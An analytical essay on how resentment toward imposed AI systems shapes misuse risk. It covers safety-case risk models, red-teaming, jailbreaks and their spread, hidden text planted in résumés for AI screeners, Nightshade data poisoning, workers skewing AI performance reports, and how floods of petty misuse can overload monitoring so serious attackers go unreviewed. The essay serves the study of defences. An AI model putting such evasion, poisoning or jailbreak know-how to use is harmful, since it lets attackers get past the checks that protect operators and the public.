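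*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would raise each of these in one scenario. They disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts, and about the damage, than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while the other quantities have no upper limit. Resentment would mainly affect how many people attack and how often, which are among the quantities the experts found hardest to agree on.

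A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. Their attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if this person spends more than two weeks on it. They estimate the yearly harm as

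R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. Safeguards reduce it by making each step take longer. To measure this delay, the developer pays a *red team*, people who attack a system to test it, and records how long they need.

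A resentful public could raise a by making more people attack, or shift f(t) towards longer times by making them more persistent, but the model allows for neither. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts each year, all independent of each other. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which rules out deployment giving anyone a motive. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by planning for more attempts than it expects.

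### How many people are hostile, and whether that changes

The hostile share of users seems small when researchers measure what people do instead of asking them. Hidden text appeared in only about 1% of résumés, and three people may account for about 50 attacks on robotaxis.

It is harder to defend the assumption that the share of users who try to subvert a system is stable. Attacks on French speed cameras surged in the winter of 2018 and had subsided by 2022. An operator that had planned for an ordinary year would have been badly unprepared for that winter.

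Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the website Virtual Uncle, the share that Anthropic rated as medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. These figures cover only people already caught, so they don't measure how many of Anthropic's users are hostile. Better AI alone could explain the rise, by making the same kind of person more dangerous.

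### Whether deployment affects hostility

Experiments have undermined the assumption that users' hostility is unrelated to how an operator treats them, at least for minor misconduct. In the study by Thiel and colleagues, fair treatment made monitored people less likely to cheat. In the one by Sun and colleagues, imagined discrimination made people more willing to take advantage of a business. But nobody has randomly imposed an AI system on some people, let others choose it, and then counted attacks. An operator therefore has reason to think its conduct affects how many people try to subvert its system, but can't quantify the effect.

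Hostility to a deployment doesn't have to become adversarial use either. Meta was recording employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI and build agents (*When workers become ‘skills’*). In May 2026, employees at several of its US offices found flyers attacking the new mouse-tracking software as an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urging them to sign a petition (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026). Meta later let workers pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to opt out (Tolomia, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, 2026).

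The protesters plainly objected to this deployment, but they voiced their objections openly and won something by doing so. Their anger may also have had a good deal to do with the coming layoffs. A threat model that treated everyone who signed the petition as a likely saboteur would, as far as anyone knows, have been wrong about most of them. Its designers would still have been right to ask what the protesters might have done if Meta had ignored them.

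### Careful people who break the rules

Some people weaken a system without any hostility toward it. In the 1990s, many security departments thought employees broke password rules because they were careless by nature. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) surveyed 139 people, about half of them at one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction company. Half of the survey respondents wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher. One employee said he had to write his down because he was "forced into changing it every month".

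Employees at the two companies objected to opposite rules, but neither rule fit their work. The technology company required individual passwords for group work, but its staff wanted shared ones. The construction company required departmental passwords for personal information such as email, but its staff wanted their own. Employees at the construction company, who could see real threats around them, took exemplary care of their own passwords.

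Only one interviewee sounds like an adversary. He used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that they would take the blame if anything went wrong. The rest mostly wanted to remember their passwords and get on with their jobs. But working around one rule lowered their regard for the others, and they became less careful in general. Security departments took this as proof that users were careless and brought in stricter rules, which required more effort.

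Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, explained the same behaviour in economic terms. They interviewed 17 employees of two large organisations and found that people weigh the trouble a security rule causes them against what it brings them. The *compliance budget* is the amount of trouble a person will accept for the organisation's sake. Beautement and colleagues argue that people comply until they reach this limit and then stop, so organisations should reserve the budget for the rules that matter most. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, later analysed 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies and again found a conflict between security and productive work.

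A budget of this kind means that a burdensome AI rule can do damage elsewhere. Suppose an employee will tolerate 20 minutes of security chores a day and already spends 15. If the company then requires a log of all AI use, which takes ten minutes a day, the employee will be five minutes over the limit and will cut something. The employee might keep the log but stop checking that a client's data is going to the right address. A manager who sees the complete log would conclude that the new rule is working.

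Time saved counts as private gain under the accounting rule, so a heavy enough burden leads people to break rules even if they don't want to retaliate. These studies are small, and the earliest predates modern AI by two decades. They also rely on people's own explanations, which tend to be flattering. Still, they fit the evidence that many workers use unapproved AI tools because the official ones are poor. A company that counts every breach as an attack will overestimate how many people mean it harm. It will also miss most of the people who put its data at risk if its threat model covers only those who mean harm.

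### A worked example

Small changes in hostility can have a large effect on risk, as the following example shows. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a system has a million users, of whom 0.1% are hostile. Each of these 1,000 people makes 20 attempts a year to defeat a safeguard, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. That makes 20,000 attempts and 0.2 expected successes a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

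Now suppose the operator makes the system compulsory and people resent it. The hostile share triples to 0.3%, and each hostile person tries twice as often. There are now 120,000 attempts and 1.2 expected successes, with about a 70% chance of at least one success. The safeguard is as effective per attempt as before, so an operator that tested only the safeguard would not have noticed the increased risk.

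The result depends heavily on who the extra attackers are and whether they copy each other.

| Invented scenario | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original level of hostility | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Three times the hostile users, twice the attempts each | 120,000 | 1.2 | 70% |
| The same, but newcomers succeed a tenth as often | 120,000 | 0.48 | 38% |
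| The same increase, but everyone tries the same 2,000 ideas | 120,000 | 1.2 | 2% |
| The same increase, and 100 people copy each success | 120,000 | 121 | 70% |

Less skilled newcomers add less risk than the same number of experienced attackers would. The original 1,000 people now make 40,000 attempts and can expect 0.4 successes. The 2,000 newcomers make 80,000 attempts, but only one in a million succeeds, which adds 0.08. The chance of at least one success is then 38%, still about twice the original figure, but most of the rise comes from the experienced attackers trying harder.

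This discount for lack of skill may be shrinking. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled people in Anthropic's set of banned accounts used about 16 different techniques on average, against about 20 for the most skilled. These counts don't measure how well people used the techniques. But if AI did make the newcomers as effective as the others, the chance would go back up to 70%.

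Copying can make a breach either less likely or much larger. If everyone tries the same 2,000 ideas, and each idea works for everyone or no one, then the operator faces only 2,000 distinct tests, however many people repeat them. The chance that at least one idea works is about 2%, the same as before the resentment if people were using the same ideas then. The extra hostility only increases the size of a breach, from 10 successes at once to 60. Angry people with no new ideas are therefore less of a threat to a good safeguard than the simple calculation implies.

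In this example, sharing what works raises the total number of successes more than tripling the share of hostile users and doubling their attempts combined. Suppose someone publishes each success, and 100 others copy it before the operator can respond. The expected number of successes rises from 1.2 to 121, or from 0.2 to about 20 at the original level of hostility. The chance of at least one success stays at 70%, because somebody still has to find the method first.

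### Attempts are rarely independent

The least realistic assumption is that users act independently of one another, whether or not resentment plays a part. People share methods, including the tool that strips expertise from workers' documents and the trick of hiding text in résumés. Serious attackers copy each other too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a way of running largely automated attacks that the company had documented in November 2025 in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

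Clymer and colleagues partly account for sharing. They warn that people who intend no harm may discover and publish *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They therefore simulate what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working for everyone. In their simulation, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer that responds within one month is in time.

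That margin exists because their attackers need weeks or months to do any harm. The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. Both conditions are doubtful for petty misconduct. Copying a trick into a résumé takes minutes, and publicity may attract people who would never have looked for a trick. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that unfold quickly as an open problem.

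Resentment could plausibly make people more likely to share ways of subverting an AI system. Someone who wants to hurt the operator benefits when strangers join in, while someone who games the system for profit has reason to keep the method quiet so the operator doesn't fix it. But people also share tricks for attention or to be helpful, and none of the studies of imposed AI has tested whether people who resent a system share more.

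### The people who train and check AI

Developers depend on people to supply data, rate a model's answers and report problems, so it matters whether these people are trying to help.

Clymer and colleagues dismiss the risk of deliberately corrupted training data because, in their view, nobody likely to corrupt a model would want to help novices develop pathogens. That is surely true of office workers and of artists who use Nightshade. But the argument covers only one kind of harm, and a person can want an AI system to do its job badly without wanting it to be dangerous. Deng, who built the tool for stripping documents, told Hou that companies were distilling workers into "a replaceable component". A worker who agrees with her has a reason to supply material that makes the replacement worse.

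Anthropic recently had to correct an assumption about the people who give its models feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people used the company's feedback platforms for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

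The company then had an AI model search the exchanges for signs of misuse, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web does not report why.

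The low count suggests that nearly all of the 50,000 were harmless, but the search was only for people seeking help with biological weapons. It could not show whether the contractors rated answers honestly, because it would not flag someone who clicked at random to finish early or rewarded bad answers out of spite.

Safety frameworks do account for hostile insiders. The most demanding level of Anthropic's policy calls for protection against even malicious employees with the highest level of access. In May 2025, however, the company amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard it was about to apply. Both provisions concern insiders who might steal a model or use it to do great harm. An employee who quietly does a poor job of training or checking a model is a different problem, which better security won't solve.

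The assumption that users will cooperate is therefore safe enough for most people and most dangers. It is weakest when those helping to build a system share a grievance about it, as workers may when their employer tells them to train their replacement.

### Severe misuse and the determined few

The people who do the most damage with AI may not care how it was deployed. Anthropic lists the attackers who used its model, Claude, as suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, spyware sellers, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. Another cluster of attackers stole companies' data and demanded payment to keep it private. Nobody had imposed Claude on these attackers. They chose it because it was useful, and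 consulting ordinary users about its introduction would not have deterred them.

On this view, resentment is irrelevant to safety, because a developer has to stop a patient, well-funded team whatever the public thinks of AI, and a defence that can do so should also hold against an annoyed customer. The worked example supports this. If the original 1,000 attackers carry on as before and resentment adds only the 2,000 less skilled newcomers, the expected number of successes is 0.28, and the chance of at least one rises only from 18% to 24%.

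Misuse reports are limited evidence of who attacks AI systems. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid its monitoring. OpenAI adds in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different stages. These reports would probably not cover clerks who sabotage office chatbots, even if thousands did.

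For catastrophic harm, though, the objection is mostly right. The research on gig workers, customers and job applicants contains no evidence that people who resent an AI system spend weeks planning mass harm. Resentful users might accidentally discover a method that a more dangerous person then uses, but developers should assume that dangerous people will find such methods anyway.

### Where numbers still matter

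The objection is weaker for harms that add up from many small acts. OpenAI's framework counts losses of more than $1 billion "arising from a single incident", so a million minor frauds that cost as much in total would fall outside that threshold, but an operator would still have to pay for them.

Petty fraud is the simplest case. In the pilot study by Espartel and colleagues, people expected an airline passenger to claim £81 more for lost luggage from an AI agent than from a human. If real passengers behaved like that, 100,000 claims would cost the airline an extra £8.1 million, though no single claimant would look like an attacker. Weak guilt alone could produce this loss, but if resentment increased the number or size of false claims, the loss would grow in proportion.

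Leaks through unapproved tools also depend on how many employees use them. A company may guard its documents well against outside thieves and still lose them because many employees, each in a hurry, put them into a chatbot. Most of these employees mean no harm. Harsher rules could lead to more leaks if they use up the compliance budget.

A few people can corrupt data enough to mislead an organisation. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as reports accumulate, but people with the same grievance skew the results in the same direction, so collecting more reports from them doesn't help. Angelo mentions employees who admitted tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI tool succeeds at 80% of its tasks, but a tenth of the staff report all of theirs as failures. The reported success rate would be 72%, and a company that had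 decided to keep the tool only above 75% would drop it. The opposite error is more dangerous. Employees who fear punishment for criticising a mandated tool may report that it works when it doesn't.

Petty misconduct by resentful users could help the few determined attackers by overloading monitoring. Anthropic's staff were able to read all 62 unexplained transcripts because the software had flagged so little. If it had flagged one in a thousand of the 133 million exchanges, they would have had 133,000 to sort through. Suppose an operator's reviewers can read 1,000 flagged cases a day and normally receive that many. If resentful users push the number to 3,000, a serious attacker's case, like any other, has only a one-in-three chance of being read by a person.

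An operator can reduce this problem by ranking cases so that reviewers see the worst first. To do that, the operator has to tell serious attackers from nuisances, and ITPro reports that this is getting harder as AI does more of the work in an attack.

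## What deployers can change, and whether it works

Serious attackers are easier to spot when there are fewer nuisances, and an operator can partly influence how many it gets. It can offer people a way round the system, explain it, consult them, hear appeals, limit what it does with their data or make it work better. It can also catch and punish more of the people who subvert the system. Most research on these options measures what people think of them, and much less measures what people do. In the table, a dash means that none of the studies discussed so far measured the effect on subversion.

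| Option | Closest evidence on attitudes | Closest evidence on subversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A real alternative | Job seekers preferred hiring systems with the option of a human evaluation, by 13 percentage points | – |
| Notice and reasons | Explaining an AI interviewer's criteria removed most of the extra stress | It also removed nearly all the extra deception |
| A say before rollout | One study of participation in monitoring measured well-being | – |
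| Appeal to a person | Job seekers preferred systems with human review of rejections, by 16 points | – |
| Limits on data use | People were less likely to want to quit an imagined job if monitoring served their development | In a survey of 197 drivers, those happier with an app's treatment of their privacy used fewer workarounds |
| Better performance | Job seekers preferred systems that made fewer mistakes, by 28.5 points | – |
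| Detection and punishment | Monitored workers were slightly more stressed and less satisfied | Telephone fundraisers faked more pledges when their company seemed to check less |

The interview experiments had low stakes, the drivers' survey shows only an association, and the fundraisers' managers checked pledges by phone, without AI. An operator choosing between these options therefore has to rely partly on reasoning about how each should work.

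### A real alternative

If people can get the same service from a human without serious loss, the AI system is no longer imposed on them. Those who object can avoid it without having to trick it. But the alternative has to be usable, because a phone line that nobody answers leaves the bot as hard to avoid as before.

Spain will soon forbid large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy, water and transport, from offering only automated customer service (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. Under Act 10/2025, a bot must let customers ask for a person at any point, and companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. Customers who are unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor.

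Because the limit applies "on average", some callers can still wait much longer. If 76 callers wait one minute and 19 wait ten, the average is 2.8 minutes, although a fifth of the callers have waited more than three times the limit. Even so, the Act will give customers a legal right to some things they now seek through workarounds, such as reaching a human by repeating "agent" to a bot.

Nobody yet knows whether the Act changes how customers treat bots. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026), although the law firm Garrigues notes that some duties to inform customers have applied for a year. Outside the basic services, the Act applies to companies with at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Researchers could test its effect by comparing how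 often customers make false claims or try to get past bots at companies just above one of these limits and at companies just below all three.

In the United States, a bill would create a similar right. Companies would have to disclose their use of AI and immediately transfer customers who ask to a human in the United States (congress.wiki, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*). The bill also aims to keep call-centre jobs in the country, so it responds to fear of job loss as well as to customers' frustration. Its official record shows no action since it went to a Senate committee on 29 July 2025 (US Congress, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025), and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session in January 2027. According to Mitchell (2025) in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, industry analysts warn that the bill could create more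 problems than it solves.

Quick access to a human makes a bot less attractive even to people who have nothing against it. Suppose the bot solves 38% of problems and a human takes five minutes. If the queue for the human is 15 minutes, trying the bot first saves time on average if the bot takes less than 7.6 minutes (0.38 × 20). If the queue is three minutes, the bot has to take less than about three minutes (0.38 × 8). A company that shortens the queue will need more staff because more people will skip the bot, and it would be wrong to read that drop in bot use as a protest.

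Being free to refuse doesn't always make AI more welcome. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 571 people to imagine getting help from an AI at work. Some had requested the help, some got an offer they could decline, and some got the help automatically. Both kinds of unrequested help threatened people's sense of competence and independence more than requested help did, and the offer was not significantly less threatening than the automatic help. Feeling threatened made people less willing to accept help. The experiment measured only attitudes and intentions, but it suggests that employers should let staff open an AI tool themselves instead of having it pop up. It also adds another possible explanation for resistance besides resentment, since a worker can feel belittled by a tool without doubting the employer's right to supply it.

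### Notice, reasons and a say

Telling people about a system in advance gives them time to object, and giving reasons shows them that the decision is not arbitrary. The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include software for hiring and evaluating staff.

That duty does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU has moved the date for high-risk systems used in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the amended *Article 113* of the Act confirms this. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers had expected. Even when the duty applies, an employer will be able to fulfil it without asking anyone's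 opinion.

Giving people reasons probably does more than giving them notice, judging by the interviews in which applicants made up less once they knew what the AI was looking for. But a detailed explanation can also help people game a system, so while an insurer can tell customers what its fraud check is for and what evidence they need, it would be unwise to publish the exact threshold that triggers an investigation. Spain's Act also requires a company that rejects a complaint to give reasons that answer every point in it, and generic replies do not count.

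Disclosure may even make some customers less honest, because people expect to feel less guilty about cheating an AI than a person. Since 2 August 2026, new chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are AI, Cooley notes. Customers still have good reason to want to know what they are talking to, but transparency rules won't necessarily reduce subversion.

Consultation gives people a say, which notice alone does not. It can also show an operator where its rules don't fit the work. In Adams and Sasse's password study, staff at the two companies objected to opposite rules, and the security departments could have learned this by asking them.

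Ordinary people can contribute a lot to such a discussion. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 488 Germans about AI that gives legal advice or mediates disputes. Their answers about legal advice covered 17 risks. Some worried, for example, that users would describe only their own side of a dispute and get skewed advice. Kieslich and colleagues note that European and German law does not require public input when companies assess such risks.

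There is little evidence that consultation changes what people do. The closest evidence is the trial in which crime fell where police officers had trained in procedural justice, but that training covered respect, neutrality and explanation as well as letting people have their say. Consultation also takes time, and is only worth doing if the operator is prepared to change its plans.

### Appeals and limits on data

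Appeals are useful for systems that people can't opt out of, because they come after the decision. Someone who can have a person correct a mistake has less to gain from tricking the software and may feel more fairly treated. In the German survey, some respondents would accept legal AI only if a lawyer or judge checked its work.

Reviewers cost money, and they may approve whatever the software decided. If appeals almost never succeed, a wrongly rejected person has little reason to appeal rather than try to trick the software. An operator can check whether reviewers are catching errors by adding some known mistakes to their cases and counting how many they reverse.

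Limits on data use address a different grievance, that a system collects information for one purpose and uses it for another. The EU's AI Act goes further for one kind of data by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's original bans, including this one, have been in force since February 2025, and according to Cooley the recent delays do not affect them. It would be hard to tell whether the emotion ban has made workers less inclined to subvert other systems, because it began everywhere in the EU at once and left no comparable workplaces without it.

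A company's promise to use monitoring scores only for staff development is more credible if the company deletes the scores or stores them where managers can't reach them. But the company then loses evidence it might later want, including evidence that would protect a worker from a false accusation.

### Better performance and stricter checks

People most commonly get round a system because it doesn't do the job, so improving it should reduce the use of unapproved tools and attempts to escape useless bots. But improvement won't satisfy everyone. Germans surveyed by Kieslich and colleagues named errors most often as a risk of AI mediation, followed by the lack of a human element, which greater accuracy doesn't address.

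Workers who fear that the AI agent they are training will replace them may have more reason to sabotage it as it improves, because a more capable agent is a greater threat to their jobs. Their employer would probably get more cooperation by guaranteeing those jobs than by improving the software.

Detection and punishment deter people by making subversion riskier. But when few people cheat, even an accurate detector can flag more innocent people than cheats. Suppose 1% of 10,000 applicants use a forbidden trick. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 90 cheats and 198 honest people. If the employer rejects everyone flagged, more than two-thirds of those rejected will have done nothing wrong and will have a real grievance. Having a person check each flag before anyone is punished would reduce this harm, but it takes staff time. Stricter checks can also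 worsen behavior they don't cover, as when coin sorters began arriving later after their employer started monitoring the quality of their work.

### Resistance as a sign of missing authorisation

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that resistance is a signal that nobody with recognised authority has approved the system, that its reasons are opaque or that people have no way to challenge it. Operators who look only at how well a system performs tend to see those who resist it as ignorant or irrational, and respond with better publicity or technical fixes. On this view, an operator who treats all the options above as ways to manage people who would otherwise cause trouble also misunderstands resistance.

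Abiri starts from the claim that AI already governs people, because it filters job applicants, sorts claims and determines whose speech others see. He defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. An accurate and safe system can still lack legitimacy. Social media companies, for example, gave far more people a chance to be heard, but the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. In Abiri's view, a company's own appeals process can make its decisions less arbitrary but can't justify its power to make them.

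Abiri draws three principles for regulation from this. *Integration* means that bodies whose authority people already accept, such as legislatures and regulators, make the important rules. *Familiarity* means publishing rules and reasons in a form ordinary people can learn and use. *Contestation* means an impartial review that can change the outcome. The strongest requirements would apply only to systems that affect matters such as speech, opportunities or legal outcomes.

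Abiri offers a theory but no new data. The theory fits workers who say an employer has no right to their expertise, but it fits hidden text in résumés badly. Most of those applicants seem to want an interview, and would probably want one just as much if a legislature had approved the screening software. An operator that treated every trick as a rejection of its authority would often be mistaken.

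French speed cameras are a harder case for Abiri's theory. An elected government had lowered the speed limit that the cameras enforced, and people destroyed the cameras anyway. Abiri could answer that many drivers no longer felt the government represented them. But if any act of resistance proves that authorisation was missing, no evidence could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure what people think of an operator's authority before the resistance begins.

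The German survey also casts some doubt on whether AI gains authority from the institution around it. People who thought AI could make fair recommendations were more willing to accept the risks of legal AI (standardised coefficients of 0.23 and 0.26 for its two uses). Thinking that the German legal system was fair made no significant difference (0.06 and 0.05). But people can accept the risks of AI without recognising its authority, and respondents weren't judging a system the courts had adopted.

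### Objections to pursuing legitimacy

If legitimacy is a belief, an operator can produce that belief without deserving it. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which the outward forms of law made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even when the policy was online censorship. Abiri uses the study to show that visible rules help, but it also shows that people can come to accept a power they have no say in. A company could likewise hold meetings about a decision it has already made and see less subversion as a result.

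Abiri warns against "ceremonies of consultation without voice". One safeguard is for the operator to say beforehand what staff or customers can still change, and afterwards publish their proposals, what changed as a result and why. If nothing was ever open to change, the operator should call the meeting a briefing. Pretending otherwise may also be risky for the operator, since negative reviews about AI were most common at companies whose talk about AI went beyond what they had put in place.

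Some systems, such as fraud checks, have to apply even to people who object, because otherwise people committing fraud could avoid them. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and its AI check catches 70% of the false ones, or 140. If claimants could choose a hurried human check that catches only 30%, and everyone with a false claim chose it, the insurer would catch 60. It would pay 80 more false claims, and honest customers would pay for them through higher premiums. The insurer can still offer a human check if it is equally strict, or explain its rejections and allow appeals.

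Concessions can also reward sabotage. If an employer drops an AI tool a week after staff tamper with its performance figures, staff learn that tampering works. But refusing any change the saboteurs want would punish colleagues who asked for the same thing openly. A sensible employer would judge the complaint on its merits, following a timetable announced beforehand, and deal with the tampering separately. Meta loosened its recording of employees' keystrokes after a public petition, which rewarded employees for objecting openly.

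### When subversion is defensible

A real grievance does not justify everything a person does about it. Defenders of civil disobedience usually ask whether protesters act openly, have tried milder means and keep the harm in proportion. Who suffers the harm also matters, especially with AI, because the people nearest to a system often had no part in the decision to use it.

The man who punched the windows of an occupied robotaxi in San Francisco may have sincerely objected to the technology, but his attack was plainly misuse. The passengers had not decided to put robotaxis on the city's streets, and frightening them could not reverse that decision. He could have complained to the company or the state without endangering anyone.

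By contrast, an artist might use Nightshade to make her own pictures harmful to AI models before she posts them, and say so on her website. A developer who reads the notice can avoid any harm by leaving her pictures out or asking for a licence. Even people who think developers should be free to train on whatever is public could accept that she may alter her own work and tell people about it. It would be different if she hid the treatment and sold the pictures to a developer as clean training data, because she would then be deceiving someone who had respected her terms.

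Protesting openly also has a practical benefit, because the operator can reply to a stated objection. The operator may mistake secret sabotage for a software fault or ordinary theft, and would then probably repair the system or tighten checks without addressing the grievance.

### A rollout that would measure the effect

A company introducing an AI system in many places can test whether letting staff appeal to a person reduces subversion. Suppose it has 60 offices and wants software to approve or reject staff expense claims. It could introduce the software in 20 randomly chosen offices each quarter for three quarters. Staff in a random half of each batch could appeal a rejected claim to a person, and staff in the other half could appeal to a second program.

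As in the test proposed for job applicants, the two kinds of review should differ only in who carries them out. The company can submit invented claims beforehand to check that both are equally quick, accurate and strict.

To measure subversion, auditors would check a random 100 claims from each office against the receipts in the quarter before the software arrives and again in the quarter after. They would ignore the software's flags when choosing claims, because checking only flagged claims would miss anyone who had fooled it. The company would also count how often staff alter and resubmit rejected claims, which is a sign of persistence. Deliberately reporting correct decisions as faults would be a sign of sabotage, because it wastes the company's time and doesn't benefit the employee. Before the rollout, an anonymous survey would ask staff whether the company has the right to use the software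 and, separately, how accurate they expect it to be.

Staggering the rollout keeps other events from distorting the comparison. If the company announces layoffs in the second quarter, offices with and without the software will all hear the news. Offices still waiting for the software also show how much cheating happens without any AI, so the company can see whether the software increases it.

With 30 offices of each kind, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 5% of claims were false in one kind of office and 3% in the other. This assumes that claims from the same office are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.01). If they were independent, 15 offices of each kind would be enough. The trial could miss a smaller effect, and it would have much less chance of showing whether the appeal works best on staff who question the company's right to use the software.

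The company would add human review to an office two quarters after introducing the software there without it. If false claims then fall to the level of the other offices, human review works even when it is added late. If they stay high, staff may have got into the habit of cheating, or may still resent how the company introduced the software.

The company could then compare the savings with the cost. If staff make 100,000 claims a year, averaging £60, a false-claim rate of 3% instead of 5% would save £120,000, provided the company would otherwise have paid the extra false claims in full. If 2,000 people a year appeal and a human review costs £20 more than one by the second program, human review would cost an extra £40,000. If human review made no difference to cheating, the company would have to decide whether it owes its staff a human answer anyway.
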